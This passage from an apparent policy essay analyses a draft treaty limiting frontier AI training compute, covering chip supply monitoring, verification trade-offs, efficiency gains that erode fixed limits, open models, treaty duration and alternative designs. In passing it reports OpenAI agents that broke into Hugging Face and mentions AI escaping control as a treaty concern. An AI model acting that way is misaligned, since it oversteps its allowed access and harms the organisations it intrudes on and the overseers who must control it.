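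The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build stronger models without exceeding the limit. The restrictions cover work on improved training methods for general models, training spread across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications would stay legal. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work.

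The draft's precedents for the numerical limits are the Washington Naval Treaty and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Its precedent for monitoring is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors check vehicles leaving former missile factories. These are reasonable precedents for the methods, but they all concerned weapons, and none capped the quality of a product that companies were selling to the public.

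The precedents for restricting research are weaker. A 1946 American law made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, but it was a national law, and nobody could use the information without scarce uranium or plutonium. The draft also cites American export controls on cryptography, which failed to stop free encryption programs from spreading abroad. An AI researcher can test many ideas on a few chips, so a research ban would face some of the same problems.

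Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but the United States and China would both have to approve it. Either could so block an inspection on its own territory, although the other would probably treat a refusal as evidence of cheating. In the companion version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of a 15-member council could approve an inspection. This would remove the veto, which the Soviet Union refused to give up under Baruch's plan for atomic energy.

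Members could respond to a violation with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attacks on AI facilities, even in countries that had never joined. The drafters acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. According to the draft, intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre of that size and could probably find one with 10,000 chips, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

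Few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on the chips, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they left the factory, although China is developing its own supply chain. Chips already sold are harder to trace.

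The 16-chip limit is meant to make hidden clusters too slow to matter. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

A large training run is easier to distinguish from other activity than most military uses of AI are, but the computing cluster that runs it may also serve scientists, paying customers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors who check how the cluster is used could learn how a company trains its models or how much computing power the country could mobilise in a crisis.

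Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a milder agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Even this, he argues, could set off a cycle:

1. A state fears that monitors will learn its secrets, so it restricts what they can see.
2. The restrictions leave the other state unsure whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger proof.
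4. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the first state's fear of spying.

Improvements in software that detects forbidden training runs can also make it better at finding secrets in harmless-looking records. For example, a series of reports that only confirmed compliance might reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

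The argument fits Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control. In the example given earlier, inspections had to offer at least a 44 per cent chance of detection, and the inspected state would accept no more than 60 per cent. If fear of new analytical tools lowered that limit to 40 per cent, no agreement would be possible, even though the inspectors had better tools.

Daley's main historical example is the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not figures from seismologists, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. But better monitoring has also helped negotiators, as when satellites made the first SALT agreement feasible. Satellites could count missile silos from outside, whereas inspectors may need detailed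 records to learn what a computing cluster is doing. Daley has shown that better monitoring could reduce the room for agreement on AI, but not that it usually does.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring to reveal whether a state complied and as little else as possible. The inspected state should be able to check what monitors collected and kept. He also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating under conditions agreed in advance, so that politicians cannot treat every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless. The two countries could start joint tests before negotiating a treaty, as scientists did for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it. Researchers have so far measured and reduced leaks in only six narrow verification tasks.

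The draft agreement would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites such as military data centres. This would protect secrets, but a state planning to cheat would have good reason to do it there.

### A fixed limit weakens every year

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The draft assumes that the number needed falls to a third each year, so a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ after *t* years to hold capability constant. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster exempt from monitoring, would take to reach the new limit.

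| Years after the agreement | Limit needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After three years, someone with an unmonitored cluster would need less than a month to train a model as capable as those at the original limit. To keep that training time at two years, governments would have to monitor anyone with more than about 0.6 of an H100's computing power.

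The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 5 to 14 months. Over three years, that range puts the limit between about 7 × 10²¹ and 1.7 × 10²³. Their data ended in 2023, before AI systems did much AI research. METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests that the older rate may now be too low.

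Governments could lower the limit as methods improved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests doing so whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than before. But each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under the agreement. American officials, by contrast, kept raising their speed limits on exported computers because ordinary machines had caught up.

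Even a fixed limit would slow progress. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, which is a fourfold increase each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this is equivalent to a twelvefold yearly increase in computation. A fixed limit would leave only the threefold gain, and perhaps less if researchers needed large experiments to find better methods. A compute limit alone could therefore delay advances in capability, but holding capability constant for decades would also require the research ban, which is much harder to verify.

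### Computation after training, and open models

Developers can also improve a model after its main training, either by training it further or by giving it more computation while it works. The draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, but 16 unmonitored H100s could do that much in about ten weeks. With more computation, a finished model can reason for longer, or many copies of it can work together. A ban on new training runs would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had already trained the models.

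The draft regulates training partly because it is easier to verify that nobody is building a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. According to the draft, the models that existed in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. The draft also says that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. METR's finding suggests that AI is close to this point, if not already past it. To control the dangerous part of AI, inspectors would then have to monitor its general use and distinguish forbidden research from the programming and scientific work that millions of people do with the same models.

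Timing matters more because some developers publish open models, which anyone can download. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and several leading Chinese companies publish theirs. If this continues, governments may have less than a year between the first dangerous model and a comparable one that anyone can download. An agreement reached after that could still prevent later models, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

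### How long the limits should last

Finke's July 2026 paper examines when states should relax a compute limit. It reviews the terms of earlier arms and environmental agreements and finds that none set a goal that would end the treaty once met. The terms mainly cover what happens if a member wants to leave early. A limit on AI needs such a goal more, because its members would be giving up benefits that they might later enjoy safely.

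Finke argues that a good condition for raising the limit should reflect the real risk, be easy to verify, respect states' sovereignty and have worked in earlier treaties. No option does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify but does not depend on safety. Progress in safety research is a better measure of risk, but experts disagree about what would count as enough. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence, because the limit would have kept more dangerous systems from existing.

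Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time a company has taken to build a frontier data centre.

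The draft of November 2025 is much stricter. It has no end date, and a departing state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. These terms would keep a state from using membership to learn about its rivals and then leaving to race ahead, but they would also discourage governments from joining. Finke's terms are easier to accept, but a state that wanted to resume development could refuse to agree on the conditions and wait for the limit to expire. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations after five years would be as productive as one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start.

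### Banning uses or creating a single developer

States could instead leave training alone and forbid particular uses, such as AI-driven attacks on power grids. This approach has better historical support. Emery‑Xu and colleagues find that the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies combines limits on their spread with norms on their use. Under such a ban, companies could keep improving their models, and governments would not need to inspect every computing cluster. But a ban on uses works by deterring people, so it offers little protection against a system that does something its developer never intended.

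At the other extreme, governments could let only one international organisation develop frontier AI. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think this would require less invasive monitoring than verified limits on many developers. As under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, any outside project would be illegal whatever its purpose. An international developer would also have no rival to race. However, Finke warns that it could become powerful compared with its member states, and it would still have to decide when a more capable model was safe to build.

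| Design | Closest historical case | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training computation | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | A kiloton stays the same, but an operation produces more capability each year |
| Advance declaration of large runs | The 1988 US–Soviet agreement to announce missile launches | A launch is visible from space, but the size of a training run is not |
| Ban on harmful uses | Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors can test for a forbidden chemical, but one AI model can do both lawful and forbidden work |
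| Single international developer | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Atomic power was not yet an industry in 1946, whereas companies already sell frontier AI |

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty also shows how long verification can delay even a simple numerical limit. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974, but it did not come into force until 1990, after they had negotiated stricter ways to measure explosions.

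Politically, the compute limit is closer to the French aviation plan of 1932. That plan would have put only large aircraft under international control, and it failed partly because the United States expected so much from its airlines. A limit on frontier AI would likewise restrict the products the leading companies compete on, and most of those companies are in the United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most.
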